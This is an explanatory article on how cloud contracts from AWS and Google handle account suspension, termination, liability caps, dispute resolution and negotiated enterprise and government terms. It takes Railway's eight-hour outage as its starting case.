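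When Railway moved its customers' workloads to its own hardware in March 2025, it deliberately left its programming interface and database with Google and considered the risk acceptable. It now plans to spread the database across AWS and its own machines and keep Google only as a backup.

Railway's customers were worse off in one respect, because they had no account with Google to recover. With the dashboard down, they couldn't reach their database backups, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*. One customer made an emergency move to Azure. Google's standard agreement gives third parties no rights, so these businesses would have to seek compensation under their contracts with Railway.

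### Which clause could have covered it

Google hasn't published its reason for the suspension, and a customer as large as Railway may have negotiated its own terms. Applying the standard terms to this case is still useful, because many smaller companies could be suspended in the same bulk action.

TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* comes closest to explaining Google's side. Without naming a source, it says Google had found a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned the affected users. Railway's report says Google did not contact individual customers before the suspension. Google may have warned only some customers, or it may have sent a warning that nobody at Railway saw, which would still count as received under the standard terms.

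If the sweep was about mining, the obvious ground for suspension is the Google Cloud terms' ban on unapproved mining, but that ground requires an actual breach. Even if one of Railway's three million users was mining, Railway would be in breach only if it had allowed it.

Section 4.1 doesn't fit either, because Railway says nobody asked it to correct anything first. Google tells project owners on a help page to expect such a request by email.

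The two remaining grounds can apply even when the provider is mistaken: protecting the services and other customers, under section 4.2(a), and suspected intrusion, under section 4.2(b). Criminals often mine cryptocurrency on hijacked accounts, so a search for mining could easily also be a search for intruders.

It is hard to determine whether Google's belief was reasonable because the suspension was automatic. The contract doesn't specify whether software can form a belief on Google's behalf, or how much checking it must do. Railway could point out that access came back within minutes of its complaint, which suggests that a phone call to its account manager would have exposed the error. Google could answer that abuse spreads too fast for phone calls, and that a rule can be reasonable even if it sometimes leads to a mistaken suspension.

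Railway seems to have the better argument on section 4.2(a), at least for an account of its size. Section 4.2(b) is riskier for a customer because it doesn't expressly require the suspicion to be reasonable. If either ground applies, Google made a mistake but didn't break the contract, and the customer has no claim for damages.

An AWS customer would have an even harder case, because some of AWS's grounds require only that something "could" happen, and a false alarm might satisfy them.

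### Google's response, and other mistakes

Google hadn't publicly explained the outage when InfoQ covered it, and it hadn't answered The Stack's request for comment. Khanduri and De Arkland wrote that their report might change after Google's internal review. They don't mention any credit or compensation. Under the standard terms, Railway could ask Google directly for the basis of the suspension.

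Google has been more open about some other errors. In 2024 it deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google staff had left a setting blank when creating the cloud. Although this wasn't a suspension, Google apologised and published the cause. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google admitted its anti-hijacking systems had wrongly suspended a developer's personal account. Google said that if someone misused its Gemini or Antigravity AI tools, it would disable only the tool concerned, after a warning. That assurance concerned personal accounts, so a cloud customer shouldn't rely on it.

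Small customers get much less attention. Google suspended the cloud access of SSLMate, a company that manages website security certificates, once in 2024 and twice in the autumn of 2025. It did not notify the company any of the three times, according to agwa.name's *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025).

### What the contracts leave to claim

A customer that proves its suspension broke the contract still has to show a loss that the contract doesn't exclude. It can then recover only up to the liability cap, which is the most that either party can owe in damages.

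Section 9.1 of the AWS agreement excludes liability for indirect losses, the value of the customer's content, and lost profits, revenues, customers, opportunities and goodwill. These categories cover most of what an online business loses when it is taken offline. In its complaint, Parler claimed tens of millions of lost users, hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost advertising, and damage to its reputation. The current clause lists nearly all of these losses.

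Unlike Google's terms, AWS's exclude liability for "unavailability of the Services", apart from any service credits due under a service level agreement (SLA). Under section 4.2(b), a customer gets no service credits for any period of suspension. Together, the two clauses leave an American customer on the standard terms with almost nothing to claim for a wrongful suspension.

The customer's best reply is that section 4.2(b) covers only suspensions that section 4 allows. Any other suspension would then be ordinary downtime, and AWS would owe credits if the SLA provided them. This reading is sensible because otherwise AWS could avoid its SLA obligations by calling any outage a suspension. But the phrase "if we suspend" isn't expressly limited to permitted suspensions, so the customer would have to persuade an arbitrator.

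Section 12.1 of Google's agreement excludes liability for lost revenue, profits, savings and goodwill, and for indirect losses, but not for unavailability. A customer could therefore claim direct costs, such as renting emergency servers elsewhere. Google would probably dispute which costs are direct, and the liability clause doesn't define "direct".

Both providers cap their liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. AWS counts only fees for the services that gave rise to the claim, so if the fault is in one database product, the customer's fees for other services don't raise the cap. A company that joined two months before the event has a cap of two months' fees. Google caps its liability for free services at $5,000.

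The cap also protects customers, but not against their greatest exposure, which is outsiders' claims about their use of the services. Section 7.1 of the AWS agreement makes the customer cover AWS's losses from such claims, and neither the cap nor the exclusions apply to that duty. If an attacker takes over a customer's servers and uses them against a bank, and the bank sues AWS, the contract doesn't limit what the customer owes AWS.

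### Eight hours in numbers

A customer that spends $10 million a year pays about $1,140 an hour, so eight hours of service cost it about $9,100. At $24 million a year, eight hours cost about $21,900. Neither amount depends on what the business lost while it was offline.

The next table uses the example of a ticket seller that spends $10 million a year. Its provider mistakenly suspends its account, in breach of contract, and the seller is offline for eight hours. During that time it loses $3 million in profit and spends $200,000 on emergency servers.

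| | AWS, American customer | Google, standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of fees, $9,100 | Payable if AWS bills them | No special rule; the customer could claim them back |
| Service credits | None, unless the customer defeats section 4.2(b) | Depends on the SLA for each product |
| Lost profit, $3 million | Excluded | Excluded |
| Emergency servers, $200,000 | Probably excluded, as a result of unavailability | Arguable, as a direct cost |
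| Cap | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million |

In this example, the exclusions remove most of the claim for the $3.2 million loss before the $10 million cap applies. A customer that negotiated only for a higher cap would therefore gain nothing.

Google's main agreement has no rule that withholds credits during a suspension. Under the agreement, Google must provide the services in accordance with the SLAs, so a customer suspended by mistake may receive credits if the product's SLA counts the suspension as downtime. An innocent customer would get no credits if the SLA excludes all suspensions, but an exclusion limited to outages caused by the customer's own violation shouldn't apply. If the SLA makes credits the only remedy for downtime, that could rule out the claim for emergency servers.

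An eight-hour outage in a 31-day month reduces availability to about 98.9 per cent. If an SLA gave a 10 per cent credit for that, the ticket seller would get about $83,000 off its next bill. The parties could also disagree about how long the outage lasted. In a case like Railway's, Google might count only the 19 minutes between the first alert and the return of account access. The customer would count at least until its disks and network worked again, because it can't use an account whose disks are unreachable.

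### Courts, arbitrators and speed

AWS sends American customers' disputes to binding arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a trial. The same clause covers contracts with its companies in Canada, South Korea, Singapore and Indonesia. Before starting arbitration, the customer must send a letter describing its claim to AWS's registered agent in Tumwater, Washington. Claims that qualify can still go to small-claims court, and either side may go to court over misuse of intellectual property.

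Arbitrators can order AWS to restore service, since the agreement lets them award the same relief as a court, but it is difficult to get an order in time. The American Arbitration Association, whose commercial rules apply, has an emergency procedure for urgent orders, and American courts will sometimes preserve the status quo until an arbitrator can act.

Other AWS customers have to use different forums. A Mexican company arbitrates in Mexico City, an Australian one in Sydney and a Turkish one in Zurich, each before three arbitrators unless the rules provide otherwise. Customers of AWS's Luxembourg company, which serves most of Europe, go to court.

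Google Cloud's standard American terms require disputes to be heard in the courts of Santa Clara County, California, and section 14.11 preserves each side's right to seek an injunction. A federal court there would apply the same tests as the court in Parler's case. Railway would have met them more easily than Parler, but no judge could have acted before its access returned at 22:29. Injunctions are useful for suspensions that last days or weeks, but after a short outage the customer can only claim money.

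The exclusions can also help a customer get an injunction. Parler weakened its case by conceding that damages could compensate it for much of the harm. A customer on today's AWS terms has reason not to concede this, because the contract excludes the damages that would compensate it for lost revenue and customers. The English Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in *AB v CD* (2014), where a contract limited the damages a company could claim. American courts aren't bound by that decision, and some may refuse an injunction because the customer agreed to the exclusion.

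### Good faith and gross negligence

Washington law governs AWS's standard American contract, and California law governs Google's. Both add a duty of good faith to the written terms of every contract. The duty affects how a party uses discretion the contract gives it, such as AWS's power to determine that a risk exists.

In its second lawsuit, Parler alleged that AWS acted in bad faith because it knew its stated reasons were false and wanted to protect Twitter, which had signed a large contract with AWS a few weeks earlier. This argument would be strong if a customer could prove that a provider had invented a security risk to help that customer's rival. But the duty of good faith doesn't usually override a right that the contract plainly grants, and Parler's undisputed violations gave AWS an honest reason to act. An automated mistake is even harder to call bad faith, unless the provider knows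 about it and leaves the customer offline.

California law also prevents a party from using a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. The liability cap in Google's agreement therefore excludes fraud and any other liability that the law doesn't allow Google to limit. The cap would probably still apply to a careless suspension.

Section 11.15(e) of the AWS agreement gives customers with accounts in EU countries more protection, because under it none of the exclusions or caps in section 9 limits liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the ticket seller were in Paris and could prove gross negligence, it could claim the full $3.2 million, subject to the ordinary rules on damages. Section 4.2(b) would still deny it service credits, since that rule isn't in section 9.

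The EU clause doesn't define gross negligence, which means something considerably worse than an ordinary error. One false alarm probably wouldn't qualify. A customer would have a stronger case if AWS knew that its software regularly suspended accounts by mistake and kept using it without a human check. The evidence would be in AWS's internal records, which the customer would have to obtain through the court.

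AWS does define the phrase for small Australian customers, in a clause about claims by third parties. That definition is met only if an employee with authority to bind AWS wilfully disregards an obvious risk. A European customer has reason to resist its use in their own case, because an automated suspension might involve no such employee.

Japanese customers get a narrower exception for gross negligence. It limits the exclusions and the cap only where applying them would violate public policy under Japan's Civil Code, and it raises the cap only by the minimum necessary.

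### Unfair-terms law for businesses

Laws against unfair contract terms mostly protect consumers, but Britain, Germany and Australia extend some of that protection to businesses. Whether a customer is protected depends as much on the contract's governing law as on where the customer is based.

**United Kingdom.** Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that contracts on its own standard terms can't exclude or limit liability for its breach unless the term is reasonable. The same test applies to a term that would let the company provide no service at all, so it could apply to a suspension clause as well as a liability cap. The provider has to prove that the term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Courts consider each side's bargaining power and whether the provider could have insured against the loss.

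English courts often uphold liability caps between experienced companies, and 12 months' fees is a common limit. AWS's terms, which allow no damages for unavailability and no service credits during suspension, would be harder to defend, particularly against a start-up that had no chance to negotiate.

A British AWS customer may be unable to make this argument, because Luxembourg law normally governs its contract. The Act overrides a choice of foreign law only if the provider imposed it wholly or mainly to evade the Act. AWS uses Luxembourg law across most of the region, so it has an explanation other than evasion. British customers also can't rely on the gross-negligence clause, which covers only accounts in the European Union.

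Section 307 of the German Civil Code makes a standard term ineffective if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party, even if that party is a business. German courts generally won't let standard terms exclude liability for gross negligence. They also restrict exclusions for a breach of the duties on which the whole contract depends, though a provider may usually limit such claims to foreseeable and typical losses. Keeping the servers available is very likely one of those duties in a hosting contract.

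A German court strikes out an excessive clause rather than trimming it to what the law allows, and the ordinary rules on damages then apply without a cap. Phrases such as "to the extent permitted by law" usually don't save the clause. A provider with a 12-month cap can therefore face unlimited liability, which is a much greater risk than the British test poses.

These rules apply to standard terms, not to clauses the parties genuinely negotiated, and normally only when German law governs the contract. A German company on AWS's Luxembourg terms can't assume they apply, and has to rely on the gross-negligence clause or on Luxembourg law.

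The Australian Consumer Law voids unfair terms in standard contracts with businesses that have fewer than 100 employees or an annual turnover below A$10 million. Since November 2023, a company that uses such a term can also face large penalties. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, would harm the weaker one and isn't reasonably necessary to protect the stronger one's legitimate interests. A court might accept that a cloud provider needs to suspend suspicious accounts quickly but still reject a clause that denies an innocent customer any compensation.

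Some Australian customers also have statutory guarantees about the quality of a service. Where the law allows, AWS limits the remedy to supplying the service again or paying to have it supplied again. For an eight-hour outage, that could mean eight more hours of computing. Larger Australian companies aren't covered by the unfair-terms rules for small businesses, so a customer of Railway's size would probably have to rely on the terms it had negotiated.

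## What enterprise customers negotiate

Large customers can often negotiate changes to a provider's standard terms, and the resulting contracts sometimes become public. Companies that sell shares in the United States must file their material contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a cloud contract can be material for a business that runs on rented servers.

Three contracts with Google show what enterprise customers obtain. Google's *Order Form* for Planet Labs, a satellite-imaging company, dates from December 2016, and its *Order Form* for Snap, the company behind Snapchat, dates from 30 January 2017. Google signed a master agreement with Block.one, a blockchain software company, in September 2020. The table compares these contracts with the standard agreement that AWS published in March 2017.

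| | AWS standard, 2017 | Planet Labs, 2016 | Snap, 2017 | Block.one, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider ends the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | No such right in the public text | No such right in the public text | No; only the customer may |
| Time to cure a material breach | 30 days, but none if AWS may suspend | Redacted | Redacted | 30 days |
| Warning before suspension for an AUP violation | None required | Request first; deadline redacted | Written request first; deadline redacted | Notice and a cure period |
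| Test for emergency suspension | Use "could" cause harm or liability | Violation "could disrupt" the service, or an intrusion | Violation "disrupts or will disrupt" the service, or an intrusion | Necessary to protect the service or obey the law |
| Suspension for late payment | Immediately | All services, even if only one bill is late | After notice; length redacted | More than 14 days late, with 7 days' notice |
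| Service after the contract ends | 30 days to retrieve data, with exceptions | None visible | 12 months, with redacted conditions | None in the general terms |

SEC rules let a company keep parts of a filed contract confidential. Snap and Planet Labs redacted mostly numbers, including nearly every deadline. A later buyer can cite Snap's contract to show that Google has accepted a cure period, but can't tell from it whether the period was 24 hours or 30 days.

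At least one listed company appears to have used AWS's standard terms. It filed the unmodified 2017 agreement as an exhibit, though it may also have had a private addendum.

### Two customers, one form

Planet Labs and Snap signed versions of the same Google licence agreement within seven weeks of each other. Much of the wording is the same, so negotiation is the most likely explanation for the differences. Snap had strong bargaining power because it committed to paying Google at least $400 million a year for five years.

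Both contracts let Google suspend a customer without waiting for a correction if there is an "Emergency Security Issue", but they define the term differently. For Planet Labs, it includes any AUP violation that "could disrupt" Google's services, its network or other customers' use. Snap's version requires a violation that "disrupts or will disrupt" one of those things. Law Insider's *Common use of Emergency Security Issues Clause in Contracts* also shows "could" in Google reseller licences, so that was probably Google's usual wording.

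Suppose a customer's program probes Google's network in violation of the acceptable use policy, and Google's engineers see a one-in-ten chance that it will slow down other customers' machines. Google could suspend Planet Labs at once, but it would have to ask Snap to stop the program first, because a one-in-ten chance doesn't meet the requirement in Snap's agreement that the program "will" cause disruption.

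Snap also had the words "automatically suspend" removed. Google may suspend Snap in an emergency "upon written notice", but a later sentence covers suspensions without prior notice, so the notice may sometimes come afterwards. A redacted sentence between the two might clarify this.

In both contracts, the other kind of emergency is "unauthorized third party access to the Services". Google's current standard terms require only a suspicion of such access. If Google's software wrongly flagged ordinary activity as a break-in, as may have happened to Railway, the standard terms might still allow suspension. Snap's and Planet Labs's contracts would not, unless some other ground applied, because no unauthorized access would have occurred.

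Both customers also negotiated a limit on emergency suspensions, which must be "to the minimum extent required, and of the minimum duration" to deal with the problem. Google may suspend the whole account only if suspending the offending project wouldn't be enough. For a company with dozens of projects, this could confine an outage to one product.

Planet Labs obtained one protection that is missing from Snap's public text. If Google suspends Planet Labs without warning, Google must give the reason on request within a fixed time, and must make reasonable efforts to lift the suspension within a fixed time after the emergency ends. Both periods are redacted. Google's standard agreement now includes both duties but sets no deadline for either.

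### A warning that the provider can't skip

For ordinary AUP violations, Snap's contract sets out a sequence:

1. Once Snap actually knows of a violation, it must make commercially reasonable efforts to remove the content or cut off the user.
2. If it fails to do so, Google may send a written notice that identifies the violation and asks Snap to act.
3. If Snap doesn't comply within the redacted period, Google may suspend the project, application or account until Snap corrects the violation.

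The first step protects Snap, which has millions of users, from being at fault for violations it doesn't know about. The public text also doesn't contain a second power like the one in section 4.2(d) of Google's current terms, which lets Google bypass the 24-hour cure period.

An undated copy of Google's master agreement form, published by the reseller Carahsoft, ends its list of restrictions with a sentence allowing Google to suspend the customer immediately. The corresponding clause in Block.one's contract with Google lacks that sentence. Block.one may have had it removed, or Google may have added it to the form later. Buyers should look for such a sentence because it can override a cure period negotiated elsewhere in the contract.

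Under AWS's standard Service Terms of April 2017, AWS would notify a customer of prohibited content and could remove it if the customer hadn't done so within two business days. AWS could suspend the services only to the extent that it couldn't remove or block the content itself. But the main agreement separately allowed AWS to suspend immediately for any breach, and the two-day period didn't apply to illegal content, threats to the services or government requests. Although the Service Terms took precedence over the main agreement, AWS could argue that the two powers didn't conflict.

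Snap's contract also reduces the risk that a warning goes unread. Google must mark every suspension notice as urgent and send a copy to the project owner's email address. Notices of breach or termination must go to Snap's general counsel by hand, courier or certified mail. An email still counts as received under the clause when Google sends it, so a buyer should also ask for a phone call to a named person for any deadline shorter than a working day.

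### Keeping the provider for the whole term

A customer that commits to several years of spending will usually want the provider to commit to the same period. According to CIO Dive, the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay AWS at least $300 million from January 2019 to December 2021, and AWS could end the agreement for convenience only after 31 March 2022, with advance notice. AWS could have ended an ordinary customer's contract on 30 days' notice at any point in those three years.

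Snap's contract with Google has an initial term of 60 months, and the public text gives Google no right to terminate early without a reason. Either side can decline to renew. Block.one's contract has no fixed end, but only Block.one may terminate for convenience, on 30 days' notice and subject to its spending commitments.

Snap's deal with AWS seems to have been looser. Fortune's *Snap Inc Signs Big AWS Deal* (2017) reported that Snap signed an enterprise agreement in March 2016 and amended it in February 2017, committing to spend $1 billion over five years. According to CIO Dive, the amended agreement continued until either party terminated it. Snap was using AWS as a backup for Google at the time, so a sudden exit by AWS would have hurt it less than one by Google.

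A provider that gives up termination for convenience may still be able to end the contract on other grounds, such as a takeover of the customer. Under both the Planet Labs and Block.one contracts, a customer whose majority ownership changes must tell Google within 30 days, and Google may then terminate within 30 days of receiving the notice. Under the Block.one contract, it may do so immediately. If investors bought 51 per cent of Block.one on 1 June and the company notified Google that day, Google could end the contract without a reason at any time until 1 July.

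The change-of-control clause is mutual but favours Google, whose ownership is much less likely to change than a start-up's. Snap excluded its own stock market flotation from the clause, and the consequences of any other change of control are redacted. A buyer could ask that the provider have the right to terminate only if the buyer is sold to one of the provider's competitors, or that the notice and transition period for other terminations also apply here.

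Early termination can also be expensive. If Snap's contract ends partway through a year, Google may bill the difference between the $400 million commitment and what Snap has paid that year. If Google had terminated for Snap's breach after Snap had paid $150 million, it could have billed Snap another $250 million. Snap owes no further shortfall payments if it leaves because Google failed to cure a material breach. Planet Labs owes its minimum even after its agreement ends, subject to redacted terms.

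### Late bills and disputed bills

Payment terms are a good place to ask for changes because the provider's risk is small and easy to measure. Google can suspend Block.one for late payment only if the payment is more than 14 days overdue, and it must give at least 7 days' notice. If Google issues an invoice on 1 March, payment is due on 31 March, and Google can suspend service from 15 April if it sends notice by 8 April. So Block.one has about six weeks from the invoice to find a missing payment.

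Snap may withhold an amount it disputes without breaching the contract, which AWS's standard terms don't allow.

Planet Labs got worse terms from Google. If it falls behind on payments for one service, Google may suspend or terminate all the Google services it uses. Google may also terminate if Planet Labs commits more than two material breaches, even if it cures each one. Google's current standard terms have no such rule on repeated breaches, so a signed contract can be harsher than a later standard agreement.

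AWS's standard terms have also become milder. In 2017, AWS could suspend a customer if it "determined" that a ground for suspension existed. The later text that ConductAtlas captured requires it to "reasonably determine" this. A customer with an old negotiated agreement should compare it with the current standard terms before renewing, because the negotiated clause may now be less favorable than the standard one.

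### Twelve months to leave

Snap's most valuable clause may be its transition period. If Snap asks in writing before the contract ends, Google must keep providing the services for another 12 months and give reasonable help with the move. Snap continues to pay during this period and can have only one. Google may still suspend the services during the transition if Snap has undisputed unpaid fees.

A year is almost four times as long as it takes to copy 10 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. More importantly, the servers keep running during that time, so Snap could move one product at a time.

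The transition clause is "subject to" a subsection that Snap redacted completely, which might exclude terminations for Snap's breach or might deal only with prices. A transition period that disappears when the provider alleges a breach fails the customers who have the least time to prepare. A buyer should ask for it to apply however the contract ends, except where continuing the service would be illegal or would endanger others.

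Snap must also make its request before the termination date. This works when a cure period comes first, but not when a contract ends as soon as the provider sends notice. A better clause would give the customer, say, 10 days after receiving the notice to make the request, and keep the services running during that time.

### Higher caps and old exclusions

Customers that spend more don't always get a higher liability cap. Snap's agreement caps Google's liability at the *lesser* of a redacted amount and the fees for the previous 12 months. Block.one, probably a much smaller customer, got a cap equal to the *greater* of 12 months' fees and its spending commitment for the year. If Google wrongfully suspends a customer that has committed to spend $12 million a year and has paid $2 million so far, the cap would be $12 million under Block.one's formula and $2 million under Google's current standard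 terms.

All three contracts exclude lost revenue, as the standard terms do. In Snap's contract, neither the cap nor the exclusion applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If Google ignored repeated warnings that its software was suspending innocent customers, Snap could try to claim all its lost revenue. After an ordinary mistake, it could claim only its direct costs. Block.one's exceptions don't include gross negligence, so its higher cap may be worth less than Snap's lower one after a serious error.

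Snap also kept its right to sue and its other remedies even when it receives service credits under an SLA, so Google can't argue that a small discount on the next bill is all it owes.

### What the AWS deals disclose

Public reports on AWS's large deals focus on money. In 2017, Pinterest committed to spend $750 million over six years "in return for negotiated concessions", according to its filing, as quoted by CIO Dive. It also had to keep a substantial majority of its monthly cloud usage on AWS. The concessions may have included better suspension terms or may only have been discounts.

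Slack committed to spend at least $50 million a year on AWS from 2018 to 2023, according to CRN's *Slack Technologies S-1 Reveals $250 Million AWS Cloud Deal*. Pinterest plans to spend a further $4 billion through 2031, according to Amazon's *Pinterest Works with AWS to Power Next Chapter of AI-Driven Visual Search*. Commitments of this size give customers leverage to negotiate, but neither account mentions suspension or termination rights, so they don't show what terms either company obtained.

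Pinterest's usage rule also reduces resilience. A company that has promised most of its workload to one provider can keep a modest backup elsewhere, but it can't split its business evenly between two clouds. Buyers often make such a promise in exchange for a discount without realizing that it makes the suspension clause more dangerous.

### What researchers found

Filed contracts show the outcome of a negotiation but not the arguments. The best-known source on the arguments is *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012) by Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden of Queen Mary University of London. They interviewed more than 20 providers, customers, law firms and other market participants between late 2010 and early 2012.

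Customers most often tried to change six kinds of terms: liability, service levels, security and privacy, exit and lock-in, the provider's power to change the service, and intellectual property. Banks, governments and other large buyers had the most success. Providers resisted because they were selling a cheap, standardised service and didn't want to take on risks out of proportion to the price.

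The study is too old to describe the current market, and its interviewees were too few to show how often customers obtain a particular clause. But its six topics still match the filed contracts well. Block.one's agreement alone includes special terms on liability, security, exit and changes to the service. *Contracts for Clouds, Revisited* (2020), a later Queen Mary paper by Johan David Michels, Christopher Millard and Felicity Turton, examined the standard contracts for 40 cloud services, so it describes where negotiations start rather than what they produce.

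### What financial firms get by law

The law entitles banks, insurers and investment firms in the European Union to some of these terms. Since 17 January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required their contracts with technology providers to contain certain clauses.

Under Article 28, the firm must be able to terminate if the provider significantly breaches the law or the contract, if monitoring reveals circumstances that could impair the service, if the provider shows weaknesses in managing its technology risks, or if the arrangement prevents regulators from supervising the firm effectively. Article 30 requires the contract to state termination rights and minimum notice periods that meet regulators' expectations, and to ensure that the firm can get its data back, personal or not, in an easily accessible format when the contract ends.

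That last rule conflicts with AWS's standard terms, which withdraw the right to retrieve data after certain terminations by AWS. Article 30 makes no exception based on who ended the contract or why. A bank on the standard AWS agreement would therefore need an addendum to comply.

For services that support critical or important functions, such as a bank's payment system, the contract must also provide an "adequate" transition period, in which the provider keeps the service running while the firm moves off it. DORA doesn't specify a number of days, but a bank could argue that a period too short to copy its data isn't adequate.

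Most of these rules help a firm leave its provider. DORA doesn't prohibit a provider from suspending a bank or require it to give warning first. A bank that relies on DORA alone might have a generous transition period after termination and still lose its payment system overnight if the provider suspends its account over a suspected intrusion.

AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer addenda for financial firms. Block.one's contract with Google predates the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), but it shows how Google writes such terms. Block.one may terminate if a regulator directs it to. Google must also keep serving Block.one during "resolution", the process by which authorities take control of a failing financial firm. Google may not suspend or terminate because of resolution as long as Block.one pays and complies with the contract. AWS's standard terms, by contrast, allow AWS to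 suspend a customer for insolvency alone.

Google may not act against a failing firm because of its resolution, but it can still act on other grounds, and a firm in that position is quite likely to miss a payment. If it does, its main protection is the 14 days' grace and 7 days' notice for late bills.

A bank reviewing a provider's addendum should check whether the transition period also applies when the provider terminates, and whether the provider can still suspend service during that period under the ordinary suspension clause. Other companies have no legal right to the same terms, but they can ask for them, and a provider that already runs a transition process for banks can't easily call it impractical.

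### What to ask for first

A buyer has the most leverage before it agrees to a spending commitment, and regains some at renewal. It rarely gets everything it asks for, so the order of its requests matters. The list below ranks changes mainly by how much they help keep a business online, and partly by how likely a provider is to agree to them.

| Order | Request | Filed or reported example | Likely resistance |
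|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No termination for convenience during the commitment | Lyft, Block.one | Low |
| 2 | Notice and a cure period for ordinary AUP violations, with no second power to skip them | Snap | Moderate |
| 3 | Emergency suspension only of the offending resource, with reasons and a deadline for restoring service | Planet Labs | Moderate |
| 4 | Transition period after any termination, and access to data during suspension | Snap, for the transition period | Moderate to high |
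| 5 | No harmful changes to linked policies, and signed terms that outrank them | Block.one, in part | Moderate |
| 6 | Compensation for a wrongful suspension | Snap, for gross negligence | High |

A customer that has promised three years of payments can reasonably ask for three years of service. The provider gives up little by agreeing, since it wants the customer's money for the whole period anyway. If the provider insists on a right to terminate early, the customer can propose 12 months' notice, the same period that AWS and Google already give before they withdraw a product.

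Suspension comes next because it is faster than termination and the standard terms protect customers from it least. A cure period and a narrow emergency clause are of little use separately, because with only one of them the provider can still suspend service without warning, either by calling any violation an emergency or by acting on an ordinary violation.

Fifth, customers ask for terms that stop the provider from undoing the other concessions. Google may update the policies linked from Block.one's contract, but not in a way that has a material adverse impact on Block.one's rights under them. This limit doesn't cover changes that the law or a material security risk requires, or changes to new or unreleased services. Block.one also gets 36 months' notice before Google withdraws a "Key Service", three times the usual period. The signed terms of Block.one's contract take precedence over the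 linked ones. A buyer has to ask AWS for this precedence expressly, because the AWS Service Terms can override even a negotiated agreement.

Compensation is the buyer's lowest priority, although liability was a leading subject of negotiation in the Queen Mary study. Compensation is paid long after an outage, and a start-up may not survive to collect it. If the provider will discuss liability at all, the buyer should try to remove the exclusion of revenue lost through wrongful suspensions before negotiating the liability cap.

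### Why providers refuse

The provider's best reason for refusing to wait 30 days before suspending an account is to protect its other customers, who share its machines and networks. If one customer sends spam, mail services may block a range of addresses that others also use, and an attack from one account can slow down other accounts. Over 30 days, one customer could harm thousands of others.

Even Snap, with $2 billion to spend, let Google keep the power to suspend service in an emergency. That suggests a buyer would waste effort trying to remove the power altogether. But an emergency only justifies stopping what causes the harm, not shutting down an unrelated payroll database, keeping a service off after the danger has passed, or ending a contract without a reason.

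Providers also reasonably want uniform rules, because one abuse team and one set of automated systems handle every customer. Those shared systems also put the buyer at risk, since a signed promise of 48 hours' notice won't keep a website online if the suspension software has no record of it. Google's automatic suspension of Railway shows that software can cut off even a large customer. A buyer should therefore ask the provider to flag its accounts so that an employee must approve any suspension, and to confirm the flag in writing.

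No provider can promise to keep a service running in violation of a court order or a sanctions law. But a customer can ask the provider to give notice where the law allows, to limit the cutoff to what the order covers, and to treat an informal request from an official differently from a binding order.

Providers argue against unlimited liability because one technical fault can affect thousands of customers at once, and the resulting claims could exceed years of profit. This is a strong argument for ordinary outages but a weaker one for the mistaken suspension of a single account, which affects one customer. A buyer could propose a higher liability cap only for mistaken suspensions, with a fixed sum for each hour offline. The provider would know its maximum loss in advance, and the customer wouldn't have to prove what it would have earned.

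## What government customers obtain

Snap and Block.one negotiated changes to Google's terms. Governments more often write their own standard terms, which take precedence over the provider's agreement. A US federal agency's contract can require the provider to keep working during a dispute, which none of the four standard agreements does.

### The American clause for commercial purchases

US federal agencies buy cloud services on terms set by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The main clause is *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023). Paragraph (l) lets the government end all or part of a contract "for its sole convenience", and the clause gives the provider no matching right.

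The government then pays for the share of the work done, plus reasonable charges that the provider can show resulted from the termination. An agency that orders a year of service for $12 million and leaves after three months would owe $3 million plus those charges. Under Oracle's standard agreement, a commercial customer can't cancel early.

Paragraph (d), which matters more for suspension, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until a dispute is finally resolved. If AWS says that an agency owes it $2 million and the agency disagrees, AWS has to keep the servers running while a government contracting officer, and then possibly a court, decides who is right. A company on AWS's standard terms would have to pay before disputing the charge.

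Paragraph (d) is weak because it covers disputes but doesn't mention suspension. If AWS detects an intrusion and blocks the agency's account, there may be no dispute yet. AWS could also say that it is performing the contract as written, because the contract includes AWS's suspension clause.

The order of precedence makes this argument more plausible. Paragraph (s) ranks the disputes paragraph second, addenda (including software licence agreements) fourth, and the paragraphs on termination and contract changes sixth. If an agency attaches the provider's agreement as an addendum, the provider's terms therefore outrank the government's right to terminate for convenience. The Environmental Protection Agency complained in the Federal Register (2019) that this order was unclear and "potentially allows" supplier agreements to supersede federal contract terms.

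### The clause that overrides supplier terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies can order from, closes most of this gap. Paragraph (w) of GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023) adds rules to every supplier agreement attached to the contract, and these rules override any inconsistent terms in the agreement.

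The table shows what they do to the AWS agreement of June 2026.

| AWS's standard term | Under GSA's clause |
|---|---|
| Suspension "immediately upon notice" | No unilateral suspension "except as allowed by this contract" |
| Termination without a reason on 30 days' notice | No unilateral termination, with the same exception |
| Changes to the agreement by posting them | Material changes need both sides' agreement |
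| Washington law and arbitration | Federal law; binding arbitration only if agency guidance authorises it |
| Customer covers AWS's losses from outsiders' claims | Unenforceable where it would commit money that Congress hasn't approved |
| Liability cap and exclusions | Not addressed |

A provider that believes an agency has breached the agreement must bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act "while continuing performance". An agency that violates the acceptable use policy may still be in breach, but the provider can't enforce the policy by cutting off the agency's service.

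AWS could argue that the exception covers suspensions under section 4.1 of its agreement, because paragraph (w) also makes the supplier's agreement "a part of a contract" with the government, and such suspensions would therefore be "allowed by this contract". The better reading is that the power to suspend must come from the government's part of the contract, because the clause uses "this agreement" for the supplier's terms and "this contract" for the whole deal, and AWS's reading would leave the ban on suspension with almost no effect. An agency can avoid the argument by listing the permitted emergency suspensions in its order.

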